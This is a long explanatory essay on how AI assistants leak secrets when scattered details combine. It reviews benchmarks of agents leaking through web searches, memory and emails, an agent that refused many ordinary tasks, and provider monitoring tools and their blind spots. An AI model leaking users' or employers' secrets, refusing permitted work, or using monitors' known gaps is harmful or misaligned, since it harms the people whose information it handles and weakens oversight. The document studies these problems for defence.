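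This sum is safe because each answer must use fresh noise, even though the two plants showed that zeros can add up to one. Thomas Steinke states this condition in *Composition Basics*. Suppose a database holds one secret bit. Its first answer is a coin toss, and its second is the secret bit, flipped if the coin came up heads. Each answer alone looks like a coin toss and would use none of the budget, but together they reveal the bit. The sum fails here because the second answer reused the first one's coin.

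### Why the budget fails for free text

The lesson of the tracker applies directly to an assistant. Refusing a sensitive question does little good if the assistant will answer two others that together reveal the answer. Dinur and Nissim's theorem doesn't apply as it stands, because it concerns repeated counts of the same fixed secrets, while Roos asks about code, then English, then suppliers. Only its general point carries over, which is that many accurate answers are dangerous together.

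The privacy budget fits free text badly. It relies on adding noise, but Roos needs her script to hold the furnace at 840 °C, and a script that holds it at 795 °C is broken. No one knows how much of the budget a sentence should use, either. An assistant could allow ten technical details per conversation, but that would block long harmless conversations and let through two details that matter.

More fundamentally, differential privacy protects records, but a secret in ordinary language isn't confined to one. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob about her divorce. Deleting her message still leaves Bob's reply about custody of the children and his message to Charlie. The paper also notes that the guarantee gets weaker as more people share a secret. If thirty Pellworth employees each have protection with an ε of 0.1, the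 process they all write about has an ε of 3, so their records together could change the probability of an output by a factor of about 20.

Ideally, the guarantee would cover each secret instead of each record, but then someone has to mark the secrets. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) applies this approach to training data. Its method prevents an attacker from telling whether the model trained on the real text of a marked passage or a blank. That could protect the sentence that Pellworth's lawyers struck from the abstract, but not the unmarked furnace script. The paper also acknowledges that one secret may reveal another.

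Few researchers have worked on this problem. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, surveyed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences. Of these, 92 per cent dealt with memorised training data or with protecting chats from direct exposure, and less than 8 per cent dealt with leaks through agents, inference and the gathering of scattered facts.

Those who do measure combination in free text have mostly given up on bits. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, built a test in which an assistant does a harmless task using several sources. In one illustration, it prepares an expense report from a bank statement, a calendar, a contact list and a search history. The sources contain a restaurant bill, a matching lunch, a recruiter's details and a search about non-compete clauses. A case is valid if the conclusion is sensitive, no single source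 supports it, and some combination does. AI judges, with an audit, decide what supports what, in place of a probability calculation. Six assistants revealed the sensitive conclusion 88.6 per cent of the time on average. (Other researchers have used a learned estimate of leakage to train models.)

This is a sensible way to measure the risk because it checks combinations as well as single items, which the example of the two plants showed to be necessary. But Qiao and colleagues started each case from the sensitive conclusion and worked backwards to the fragments that would reveal it. An assistant helping Roos has only the fragments and would have to work out that there is a conclusion worth protecting.

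## Can today's models tell when details add up, and can they be trained to?

An assistant's own web searches can also add up to a leak. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) measured how much an assistant leaks this way, then trained a model to leak less. This is probably the closest test so far of Roos's problem, because the secrets belong to companies and often come out only when someone reads several searches together.

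### An observer who sees only the searches

The assistant in the experiment works for one of three fictional companies, which include the food retailer Lee's Market. It can search the company's private documents and a fixed collection of web pages. Each of the 1,001 tasks is a chain of two to seven questions, where the answer to one question supplies a detail needed for a later one. In 790 of the chains, some answers are in the private documents and others are in the web pages.

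In one example, the assistant has to find out how much Lee's Market's online traffic grew in 2020. It searches the web twice, but the answer, 15 per cent, is in a private document. The next question is about something else that was also 15 per cent, so the assistant includes that figure in a third web search. No single search contains both the company's name and the growth figure, but someone who reads the searches in order can guess that the assistant found the number it wanted and moved on to the next question.

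The observer is another language model, StepFun-3.5-Flash. It sees the web searches in the order the assistant made them, and nothing else. Gurung and colleagues measured three levels of leakage:

- Intent leakage means that the observer can work out which questions the assistant was researching.
- Answer leakage means that the observer can answer questions about the private documents when someone asks them.
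- Full-information leakage, the most serious level, means that the observer can state private facts about the company without any question to guide it.

StepFun also judged whether the guesses were correct. The main leakage figure is the share of runs in which at least one answer or stated fact was fully or partly correct, so it leaves out intent.

The researchers designed the tasks to encourage leaks. They had a model write a few trial searches for each candidate web question, and they rejected the question if none of the searches contained the detail carried over from the previous step. The results are therefore good for comparing models, but they don't show how often an ordinary office assistant leaks information.

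### Better research, more leaks

Most of the experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. The researchers tested it on a company not used in training.

| Version of the model | Tasks fully solved | Runs that leaked private facts | Runs that revealed the research question | Web searches per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | 34.0% | 51.1% | 3.8 |
| Original, with a cautionary prompt | 44.5% | 25.5% | 39.1% | 3.2 |
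| Trained for the task only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 63.5% | 7.4 |
| Trained for the task and against leaks | 58.1% | 6.5% | 24.2% | 5.1 |

The cautionary prompt explained how searches could leak information. It reduced leakage a little, but mainly because the model searched less, so the model also solved fewer tasks. The same warning had very different effects on other models. Leakage from Gemma4-31B fell from 9.7 to 1.9 per cent, while StepFun, this time used as the assistant, leaked in about 40 per cent of runs with or without the warning. A company that relies on such a prompt would have to test it on the exact model it uses.

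Training the model only on the task made the leaks much worse, although it didn't reward leaking. The model learned to search about twice as often, which gave the observer more to read. Adding the cautionary prompt to this version had no effect. This is worrying because developers have strong reasons to train assistants to find the right answer, and a company that trained only for that could make its product leak more without noticing.

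Gemma4-31B solved more tasks than any other untrained model (63.6 per cent) and leaked the least, so good research doesn't require leaky searches.

### How the penalty works

Gurung and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes rewarded choices more likely. They rewarded the model for searching in the right place, finding the document with the answer and choosing to read it. For the last version in the table, they also penalized leaks.

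Having a large model judge every search would have cost too much, so the researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-4B as a classifier. It reads a list of searches and the private facts they might reveal, then estimates the probability that the searches leak something. Before training, it flagged almost every list, though only 29 per cent leaked anything. After training, it caught 76 per cent of the leaks, and about 62 per cent of its warnings were correct.

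The assistant sends its searches in batches. If w is the newest batch and W is all the recent searches including w, the penalties are

direct = max(0, P(w) − 0.5)

mosaic = max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))

and training subtracts the larger one from the reward. The direct penalty applies when the new batch would probably leak something to a person who had seen no other searches. The mosaic penalty compares the recent searches with and without the new batch, so it applies when the batch makes the collection more revealing. It is a rough version of marginal leakage, with a classifier's estimate instead of bits. Because of the 0.5, there is no penalty until a leak is more likely than not.

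Suppose Roos's assistant searches for conference talks about Pellworth's coatings, and P is 0.2. It then searches for ceramics that fire at 840 °C. This search alone scores 0.1, so the direct penalty is zero, but P for the two together is 0.8. The mosaic penalty is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If another search about the temperature raises P to 0.82, the mosaic penalty is only 0.02, because the first two searches had already revealed most of the information. A search for "Pellworth 840 °C" would still incur the direct penalty, however much the assistant had already revealed.

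Both penalties reduced leaks. The trained model leaked in 6.5 per cent of runs with both, 15.1 per cent with only the direct penalty, and 14.5 per cent with only the penalty for leaks that came from combining batches. The gap between 15.1 and 6.5 may understate the value of checking combinations, because one batch can contain several searches and the direct penalty already covers combinations of searches within a batch.

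However, the mosaic penalty's W includes only the searches for the current question and the one before it. A penalty that treated Roos's three requests the same way would have dropped the furnace script by the time she asked about powder K.

The reward scheme also would not teach the model to leave a question unanswered when the secret is worth more than the answer. A batch that finds the right document earns 1.25, while one that looks in the right place but misses it earns 0.25. The penalty never exceeds 0.5, so a leaky search that finds the document still earns at least 0.75. The model does best by finding the document discreetly, and it evidently learned to do that.

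### What the trained model still gives away

After the privacy training, the model named the company in 16.8 per cent of its web searches, down from 42.9, and included a percentage figure in 5.3 per cent of them, down from 17.3. It still found the web documents it needed about as often as the version trained only for the task. The test company was new to the model, so it must have learned a general habit and not just a list of names to avoid.

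The habit sometimes fails because an observer can piece searches together like a mosaic. In one run, the trained model searched for recent security changes at MediConn Solutions, another of the fictional companies. It then searched for how password policies affect break-in attempts at healthcare firms in general, without naming MediConn. The observer combined the two searches and partly recovered a private fact about MediConn's passwords.

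Leaving out the company's name may also protect less in practice than in the experiment. The observer in the experiment sees only the text of the searches, but a real search provider often knows which customer sent them. If the searches come from Pellworth's account, the provider can link them to Pellworth even if they never name it.

The researchers repeated the evaluation on 100 test tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, which had played no part in the training, as both observer and judge. Opus found leaks in 52.0 per cent of runs for the original model, 75.7 per cent after task training and 14.3 per cent after privacy training, compared with StepFun's 38.3, 49.7 and 7.3 per cent on the same tasks. Opus may be better at guessing secrets or more lenient in judging the guesses, but both sets of results show that privacy training cut leaks by more than two thirds.

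The results for intent are much less reassuring. Opus worked out what the privacy-trained model was researching in 75.7 per cent of runs, down from 96.3 per cent for the original. StepFun did so in 19.0 per cent of the same runs, so estimates of how well the training hides the research question differ widely. The penalty covered only private facts, so any fall in intent leakage was a side effect, even though the research question may be the most valuable information for a research company to protect.

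Gurung and colleagues repeated the training with Gemma-3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. Training for the task alone again increased leaks, and the privacy penalty removed most of the increase. A very low leakage rate can mean that an assistant isn't doing much. The original Gemma leaked in only 0.7 per cent of runs, but it hardly ever searched the web and solved 7.4 per cent of the tasks. After privacy training it solved 18.9 per cent and leaked in 3.7 per cent.

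### Deleting details before the search goes out

A much simpler defence is software that removes named entities, such as companies, dates and percentages, from each search before sending it. A mild version removed only the entities the assistant had already seen in private documents. It cut the original Qwen model's leakage from 34.0 to 11.6 per cent, and the model solved as many tasks as before. Removing every named entity cut leakage to 3.8 per cent, but task success fell to 42.5 per cent.

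The filters also worked well with the privacy training. With the mild filter, the trained model leaked in 2.0 per cent of runs and still solved 57.5 per cent of the tasks. With the strict filter, it leaked in 1.1 per cent of runs and solved 52.6 per cent of the tasks.

The mild filter is probably the most practical result here, since a company could install one without training anything. It wouldn't suit every search, because if powder K appears in Pellworth's internal documents, the filter may delete its name, and the assistant will then be unable to search for its suppliers.

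These percentages are best treated as approximate. The researchers trained only small models, and trained each version only once. StepFun wrote the list of private facts, labelled the classifier's training examples and did most of the judging, and Opus also had to work from that list. Two of the researchers checked the questions by hand, but nobody checked whether a person would consider each fact sensitive. For example, the share of MediConn's office equipment that reached the end of its life in 2023 counts as much as any other fact on the list. Each observer also saw all the searches for one task and none from any other, so the experiment did not test what happens when details come out over several weeks.

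### Models that draw the conclusion and report it

Another way to test whether models can tell when details add up is to check whether their own answers reveal a sensitive conclusion. Qiao and colleagues tested six models and found that they usually did reveal it. The models also completed 98.0 per cent of their tasks, so the leaks were not caused by confusion.

The models also had no trouble combining details. They revealed the conclusion in 78.7 per cent of cases when it depended on two sources and in 93.4 per cent when it depended on five. If combining the pieces were the hard part, the figure should have fallen. It may have risen because each source also held something the task needed, so a thorough answer tended to bring all the pieces together.

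Qiao and colleagues also examined the written reasoning that four of the models produce before they answer. The sensitive conclusion appeared in the reasoning in 3,295 of 4,000 runs. In 440 of these, about 13 per cent, the final answer left it out. So these models can usually tell what the details add up to, but they seldom treat it as something to keep to themselves. (Reasoning can be a leak as well, if the provider shows it to users.)

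The models could have completed the tasks without leaking. In one background check, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B each had to determine whether an anonymous record matched an identity file. GPT-5.4 reported only that the record and file matched. Qwen3-32B also explained, without being asked, that a code in the record referred to custody and a court outcome.

Prompts helped only modestly here too. The researchers tried telling the models to include only what the task required, to consider who would receive the answer, or to follow privacy law. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, the best of these instructions lowered average leakage across the four models from 89.4 to 86.7 per cent. When they reasoned first, the best instruction lowered it from 81.4 to 69.8 per cent, presumably because they could apply the instruction before answering.

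The researchers then trained Qwen3-32B on examples of safe, complete answers, followed by pairs of better and worse answers. On a separate set of 500 cases, leakage fell from 78.4 to 64.8 per cent and task completion barely changed. This improvement is much smaller than the one the privacy penalty achieved for web searches. The tests are too different to compare directly, but an assistant can often rephrase a search to leave out a detail, while an answer may need the details that reveal the conclusion.

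Assistants are also good at combining details when someone asks them to. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that gathered facts about a person from public websites, starting with little more than their name and employer. It produced a detailed profile in under ten minutes for less than $3, and over 90 per cent of the facts were correct.

### Contextual integrity

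Many researchers who want assistants to be more discreet start from contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, passing on information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting in which people shared it. For example, Roos may discuss the firing temperature with a colleague on the project, but not with a powder supplier.

In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested whether computer-use agents, which operate a person's email, calendar and other apps, respect such norms. In one example, a user asks an agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal items from the same shopping list. Each of the 117 scenarios specifies what the message must contain and what it must leave out. Most involve a vague request, such as "summarise my list", where the agent has to work out how much to share.

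On average, the 15 agents leaked something in 67.9 per cent of scenarios, and 12 of them leaked in more than half. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it should have in 96.6 per cent of scenarios but leaked in 98.3 per cent, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 included everything in 81.2 per cent and leaked in only 13.7 per cent. Another agent leaked in 18.8 per cent, partly because it refused to do the task in 41.9 per cent of scenarios.

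The average rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because software generated the scenarios by searching for requests on which trial agents leaked. The contrast between Opus and Gemini is better evidence, since both faced the same scenarios. It shows that a capable agent can be fairly discreet, at least with everyday information. Three simple safeguards also reduced leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points among the runs in which the agents attempted the task, and made the messages more complete. (These models date from earlier in 2026, so the exact figures are probably already out of date.)

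In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to follow such norms. This is promising for cases like the shopping list, because most people agree about what shouldn't go to a colleague and a trainer can write down the right answer in advance. It is harder to see how it would work for Pellworth. A model might well learn that employees shouldn't discuss unreleased products with suppliers, but it wouldn't learn from any general norm that 840 °C describes one.

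Contextual integrity also doesn't, by itself, address whether details add up to something sensitive. In Goel and Gurevych's test, each forbidden item is inappropriate to share with that recipient on its own, so an agent could pass by checking the items one at a time.

### When several assistants hold the pieces

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil and colleagues, 2025) examines a case where the details are spread among several agents. According to Qiao and colleagues, a hostile agent in the experiment questions the others in turn and combines entries from their separate tables to work out something sensitive.

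At Pellworth, a purchasing agent might have records of which powder went to each numbered project, while a laboratory agent has records of the furnace temperature for each. Neither would reveal much by answering a question about project 17, but the two answers together would link powder K to 840 °C. Training each agent to recognise a revealing combination wouldn't be enough in this case, because each would see only one of the two details.

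Most of these tests are about personal data, and not all of them test combinations.

| Test | Secrets | Must details combine? |
|---|---|---|
| Gurung and colleagues | Company figures, dates and partners | Often, but one search can also leak |
| Qiao and colleagues | Mostly personal; one of five groups covers proprietary information | Always |
| Goel and Gurevych | Everyday personal and workplace information | No |
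| Chen and colleagues | Personal | For the deepest facts |
| Patil and colleagues | Sensitive attributes in structured tables | Yes |

None of the tests centres on unpublished research. Even the company secrets are mostly business figures, such as the number of job applications in one quarter or the cost of staff training. A model can guess from the kind of document that a company's internal sales figures are private, but it needs knowledge of the field to recognise that a furnace temperature is a breakthrough, and these experiments hardly test for that.

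### How to teach a boundary without revealing the secrets

Training a model not to leak secrets normally requires showing it examples of what it must not reveal. Gurung and colleagues had such examples because they invented companies with a full list of secrets. Examples are much harder to get for nuclear weapons, because the people who know which details are dangerous are not allowed to share them with an AI company.

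Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the American nuclear stockpile, found a way around this for a classifier announced in August 2025. It labels conversations about nuclear technology as "concerning" or "benign". NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then drew up a list of indicators to separate possible weapons development from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into the classifier.

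Anthropic and the agency tested the classifier on synthetic prompts because the agency couldn't share classified knowledge and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate more than 300 concerning and benign prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and ran them through the classifier. The agency checked the results against the correct labels, Anthropic used its comments to improve the classifier, and they repeated the process.

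This lets a company learn roughly where a boundary lies without learning why it is there. An expert can say that a prompt is concerning without explaining which physical fact makes it so. The indicators still reveal what the agency worries about, and each correction narrows down where the boundary is. The agency evidently judged this disclosure acceptable.

In the test, the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and raised no false alarms, so 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. This is a strong result, but a few hundred prompts are too few to show how rare false alarms would be across millions of conversations.

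The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic began using it on a portion of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Summarising flagged conversations together in a further step showed that these were harmless. Real conversations were harder to sort than the synthetic prompts, which had been clearly harmless or clearly concerning. The classifier also caught some deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

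Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that providers can struggle to tell a legitimate nuclear researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb. An unknowing leak is even harder to recognise because the user is a legitimate researcher with no bad intention to detect. Anthropic built its nuclear classifier to catch misuse, and the published results don't show whether it would detect an engineer accidentally giving away something sensitive. They also don't include a test of harmless prompts that become concerning only in combination.

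Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, dismissed the project as "security theater". She argued that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is moot. Her argument assumes that a model can reveal only secrets it has read. But the physicists in the Livermore experiment had no access to secrets either, and they produced an apparently credible design from public sources. Lack of access is a stronger objection to the classifier itself, which has also never seen the secrets and learned only from the indicators and examples it was given. If a dangerous detail looks nothing like them, the classifier will probably miss it.

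In early 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company. Relations have at least partly recovered, since Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists new federal work from October 2026, including a $150 million commitment to a government science programme. It is unclear whether the partnership's work on the nuclear classifier continued.

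Pellworth could use the same method to protect its process from its own assistant's provider, but it would have to decide how much to reveal in the indicators. "Flag any coating fired below 1,000 °C" would be accurate, but anyone who read it would learn that Pellworth cares about low temperatures. "Flag any furnace temperature in a conversation about coatings" reveals much less, but it would interrupt every engineer who asked about ordinary firing at 1,200 °C and would still miss Roos's script, which never mentions coatings.

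## Who can see enough of the picture to judge?

Even a model that is good at spotting revealing combinations can't spot one if it sees only a single piece. Roos made her three requests in separate conversations over more than a month, and few people or systems could have read them together.

| Who is looking | What they can see | What they miss | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant in one conversation | One request and any attached files | The other two requests | Nothing extra |
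| The assistant with memory | Whatever it kept from earlier conversations | Details it dropped, and other accounts | A lasting profile of the user |
| The provider | Stored requests from all its customers | What Pellworth considers secret, and requests to other providers | An outside company studies Pellworth's work |
| Pellworth | Requests from work accounts, and its own plans | Personal accounts | An employer reads what its staff type |

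### One conversation at a time

In March the assistant receives a furnace script with a bug. The script doesn't mention coatings, so even an excellent model could not detect a leak from it. Judging each conversation alone doesn't reduce Roos's privacy any further, because the model has to read her request anyway, but it can only catch leaks contained in a single conversation.

If Roos had asked everything in one long conversation, the assistant would have had all three pieces. It still wouldn't have known that Pellworth's lawyers had removed a sentence from the abstract. It could search the web to find out whether low-temperature firing was already public, but Gurung and colleagues showed that such searches can reveal the secret.

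### Assistants that remember

Many assistants now carry details between conversations by saving notes about the user or searching old chats. Such an assistant might recall the furnace script when Roos asks about powder K in April.

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited the memory of five assistants: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika. In June and July 2026 they opened free accounts for two invented people, each with about 83 personal details unusual enough that an assistant was unlikely to guess them. The invented people mentioned these details while asking for ordinary help, and never asked the assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history, left the saved memory in place and checked what each assistant had retained.

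ChatGPT had kept 80.7 per cent of the details and Claude 31.3 per cent. The average across the five assistants was 48.9 per cent. Memory would therefore give an assistant a patchy version of Roos's history, and she couldn't easily check which parts it had. Asking about each detail directly revealed, on average, 21 percentage points more of the details than the page where users can inspect their memories.

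Assistants remembered more when the researchers pasted in documents containing phrases such as "remember". Copilot kept 65.1 per cent of the details instead of 39.8 per cent. An engineer who pastes in a colleague's email saying "remember to hold it at 840 °C" might save the temperature without meaning to. Deleting everything helped, but two days later ChatGPT still disclosed details from the ordinary chats in response to 26.7 per cent of direct questions, compared with 0.6 per cent for Claude and none for Gemini.

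Remembered details can also reach other people through email. Jarin and colleagues tested this only with Gemini, because the other assistants in the experiment didn't send emails by themselves. They counted a leak when the email the recipient got contained a detail that nobody had mentioned in the current conversation. The leakage rate was 31.9 per cent, and 59 of the details leaked at least once, including a home address and an immigration status. The researchers assumed that a hostile or accidental prompt would trigger the leak, and they tested personal details, not research. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary office email would leak remembered details.

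In Roos's case, the assistant might write to powder suppliers for her in April, remember the March script, and add, to be helpful, that the powder has to work at 840 °C. Remembering the script could let the assistant notice the connection, but it would also let the assistant disclose it to the suppliers.

### How a provider reads across conversations

A provider stores far more conversations than its staff could read. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described in February 2025 how Anthropic uses models to do most of the reading. Anthropic developed the method for a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site, or might be running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A single click looks the same in both cases, so a classifier that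 judges one request at a time can't tell them apart. Hierarchical summarisation has four steps:

1. A model reads one exchange, meaning a request and its reply, and condenses it to a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). The summary covers what the user wanted and any effects in the real world.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports what the user has been doing and what harm it might cause. The report cites the exchanges that support it.
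3. The model assigns the activity to a level of harm, following written guidance with examples.
4. A member of staff reads the worrying reports, then checks the cited exchanges and a random sample of others.

Anthropic also tells the model to flag obvious harm that its guidance doesn't mention, and the model did so with attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Staff judged 96 per cent of the first-step summaries accurate enough, and 98 per cent complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Reading conversations together can also clear people of suspicion, as it did with the nuclear classifier's false alarms.

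This method reads one person's requests together, so it comes closer than any other existing tool to what Roos would need. But it would probably fail at the first step. A sensible summary of her March request is "user fixes a timing error in a furnace script", which leaves out the 840 °C. The staff who rated the summaries were checking for misuse, and a summary could pass that check without the number that matters here. Even if the summary included it, the later steps are meant to find users doing something harmful, and Roos is only doing her job.

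Anthropic's other tool, Clio, analyzes conversations across many accounts. One model identifies each conversation's topic, software groups similar topics, and another model describes each group (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024, *Clio*). Clio exposed a network of accounts all asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject, although no single conversation broke the rules. It is also cheap, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations in 2024.

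Clio groups similar conversations, but the pieces of a mosaic are often very different. It would put Roos's script with other people's debugging, her abstract with their editing, and her question about powder with their purchasing. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare patterns and may miss misuse spread subtly over requests to different models.

When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude, it discards groups with too few accounts and any group whose description contains private information. For safety investigations, it turns off both protections, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts.

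### What zero retention and local models take away

These methods all need stored conversations, so a zero-retention contract rules them out. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, automatic checks still run under such a contract, but only on one interaction at a time. If Pellworth had such a contract, the provider couldn't connect Roos's three requests unless she made them in one long conversation.

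Anthropic decided that this wasn't enough for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days' storage for Fable and Mythos models, because some misuse can only be detected across many requests. Eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention. Even 30 days could be too short for Roos, because the script from early March might already be gone if she asked about powder K after the first few days of April.

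Both companies are trying to find patterns across requests without giving their staff access to the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, sends the company a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI's developer documentation now lists it as a form of zero retention.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a different arrangement, which the company planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. A customer can keep the logs in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems check recent activity and send any warnings to the customer's staff. At Pellworth, a warning would reach someone who could judge it. But the systems look for stolen or leaked credentials and for serious misuse, such as efforts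 to develop cyber or biological weapons, and nothing suggests that they would flag a furnace temperature.

Pellworth could avoid the provider by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. No outside company would then store the requests or be able to warn about them. Research POP notes that this requires technical resources and may mean giving up some features. A local assistant could still put the firing temperature back into a public abstract, and it protects only the people who use it. Zhang reports a warning from David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, that information may not be safe even if its owner avoids commercial AI systems entirely.

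### Whoever finds the mosaic also has it

If hierarchical summarisation worked perfectly on Roos's requests, the resulting report might describe an engineer at Pellworth who has apparently found a way to fire a coating at 840 °C with powder K and is preparing for production. A thief could then learn this from one paragraph, instead of having to find three requests among thousands and know enough about ceramics to connect them.

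Anthropic gives its summaries the same access controls as the original conversations, according to Sumers and colleagues. That is a sensible minimum, but a summary may need stricter controls because it can state a link that none of the originals contains. This is the reasoning behind section 1.7(e) of the classification order. A provider could instead store a warning with no explanation. A stolen warning would do less damage, but nobody could check whether it was right, and a thief could still use a list of flagged customers to work out where to look.

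The provider might also want the information for itself, which was Howarth's concern in *Science* in October 2026. According to Research POP, analysing many conversations together could show where researchers are stuck and which problems they are close to solving, even without a complete result or anybody's name. Small fields are especially exposed, because a few people who keep asking about an unusual problem stand out.

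Imagine nine laboratories in the world work on firing coatings at low temperature. In January they mostly ask AI assistants why samples crack, but by May several are asking about powder K and larger furnaces. Someone who saw only monthly topic counts, with every name removed, would know which powder to try.

Howarth presented this as a possibility, and there is no evidence that a provider has done it, including in the disputes over Navier–Stokes and the enzymes. But providers do study how scientists use their products. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics, or roughly 275 each. Its main findings are about general habits. For example, reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's use. Sorting the same messages by research problem probably wouldn't be much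 harder.

Anthropic has written rules for a related risk, that sharing data about conversations with researchers could expose people or companies. Anthropic (2026) described a pilot in which three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and saw only grouped results. The *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the harms the company wants to prevent when it shares such data, including linking a recognisable company to unannounced product plans and attributing a sensitive fact to the members of a small, identifiable group. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users or cause another listed harm, and failed. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed with synthetic medical chats that grouped summaries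 can still expose individuals. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring further protections.

These rules don't settle Howarth's concern, because they cover what Anthropic shares with outsiders, not how it uses Insights internally. Anthropic also regards broad patterns among anonymous users as a legitimate subject of research, unless the group is so narrow that it exposes its members. Knowing that a whole field is turning to powder K might be very valuable even if it exposes nobody.

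*Urania* (2025) offers a stronger guarantee by producing usage summaries with differential privacy. But that guarantee also makes the summaries useless for detecting a leak like Roos's, because her requests would barely change them.

### The employer's view

Unlike the provider, Pellworth knows that the process is secret, why its lawyers cut the sentence from the abstract, and what powder K is for. Similarly, Iversen's university can look up whether the sponsor of her sensor tests may veto publication, which affects whether export controls apply.

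This is a good argument for leaving detection to company filters, which check text before it goes to an AI service, and to research-security offices, which protect an institution's work from theft and foreign interference. Collecting the pieces at Pellworth also adds less risk, since Pellworth already has the secret. Many business customers told Anthropic they wanted their own staff to review warnings, because those people were already trained and cleared to see the material.

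Detection by the employer has drawbacks too. Someone in the security office may read a colleague's questions about a medical problem or another job. A filter that recognises Pellworth's secrets needs a list of them, which would be worth stealing. To catch combinations of details, it also has to keep a history of what each person has sent. A university office may know less than Pellworth does. It can look up a contract, but it probably doesn't know what a doctoral student discovered last week.

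The main objection is that offices and filters can't monitor what people type into personal accounts. If Roos fixes the script on her own phone one evening, Pellworth has no record of it. Zero retention won't help her either, because Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes the company's consumer plans from it. It's hard to know how often this happens, and strict monitoring at work could make it more common. Bans are equally hard to enforce. Mehr, the auditory scientist in Auckland, has advised students not to use commercial models at any stage of their research, according to Zhang, but a laboratory can't check what its students do at home.

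Suppose Roos uses her personal account for the script and her work account for the abstract and the powder. The provider receives all three requests, but from two accounts with no obvious connection. Pellworth sees only the two from work. It knows what powder K does, so those two are probably enough for it to realise that she is giving the process away, but it won't find out that she has also disclosed the temperature.

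## Should an assistant watch for this at all, and in whose interest?

The assistant, the provider and Pellworth could each watch for some of what Roos gives away, though nobody can see all of it. Whether they should depends a good deal on whose interests they would be protecting. A system that saves Roos from a careless mistake could also stop her from telling a regulator something it needs to know.

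### Four interests that can conflict

The case for watching is easiest to make when the secret belongs to the user. Suppose Iversen's grant leaves her free to publish, and she wants to be first with her sensor results. If an assistant told her that her table and her earlier questions together reveal the design, she could remove the column of thicknesses, use a different tool or carry on as before. The warning would take her only a few seconds to read. Such warnings serve her, but only as long as she can turn them off. Some researchers would rather have good help than perfect secrecy, and they may dislike an assistant keeping a history of their work, even to warn them, more than they dislike the leak.

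An employer's interest usually matches the user's. Roos doesn't want to leak the process, and she could lose her job if she did. If Pellworth pays for the assistant and tells it to flag firing temperatures, Pellworth is only deciding how its own tools handle its own secrets, which is hard to object to if the staff know about it. On Roos's personal account, Pellworth is not a customer and has given no instructions. The assistant can still warn her there, but it would do so because she would want to know.

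Roos's interests and Pellworth's differ when she wants to disclose something. If fumes from powder K were making furnace workers ill, she might ask the assistant for help with a letter to the safety regulator. The letter would have to name the powder and the temperature, and Pellworth would much prefer that she didn't send it. An assistant that guarded Pellworth's secrets for Pellworth's sake would work against its own user. It would also be stricter than American trade secret law, which since 2016 has protected people who disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime.

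A government's case is different because most users have never promised to keep its secrets. An employee with a security clearance has, and may be grateful for a reminder that two unclassified facts shouldn't go in the same email. But Gorman had no clearance and used only public websites. If an assistant had refused to help him map the cables in case the government wanted the map kept secret, it would have restricted him when no official had decided it should. Pozen's complaint about mosaic claims would apply even more strongly here, because someone who is refused classified records can challenge the refusal in court, but a user can't take an assistant to court to find out which combination of facts led to the refusal.

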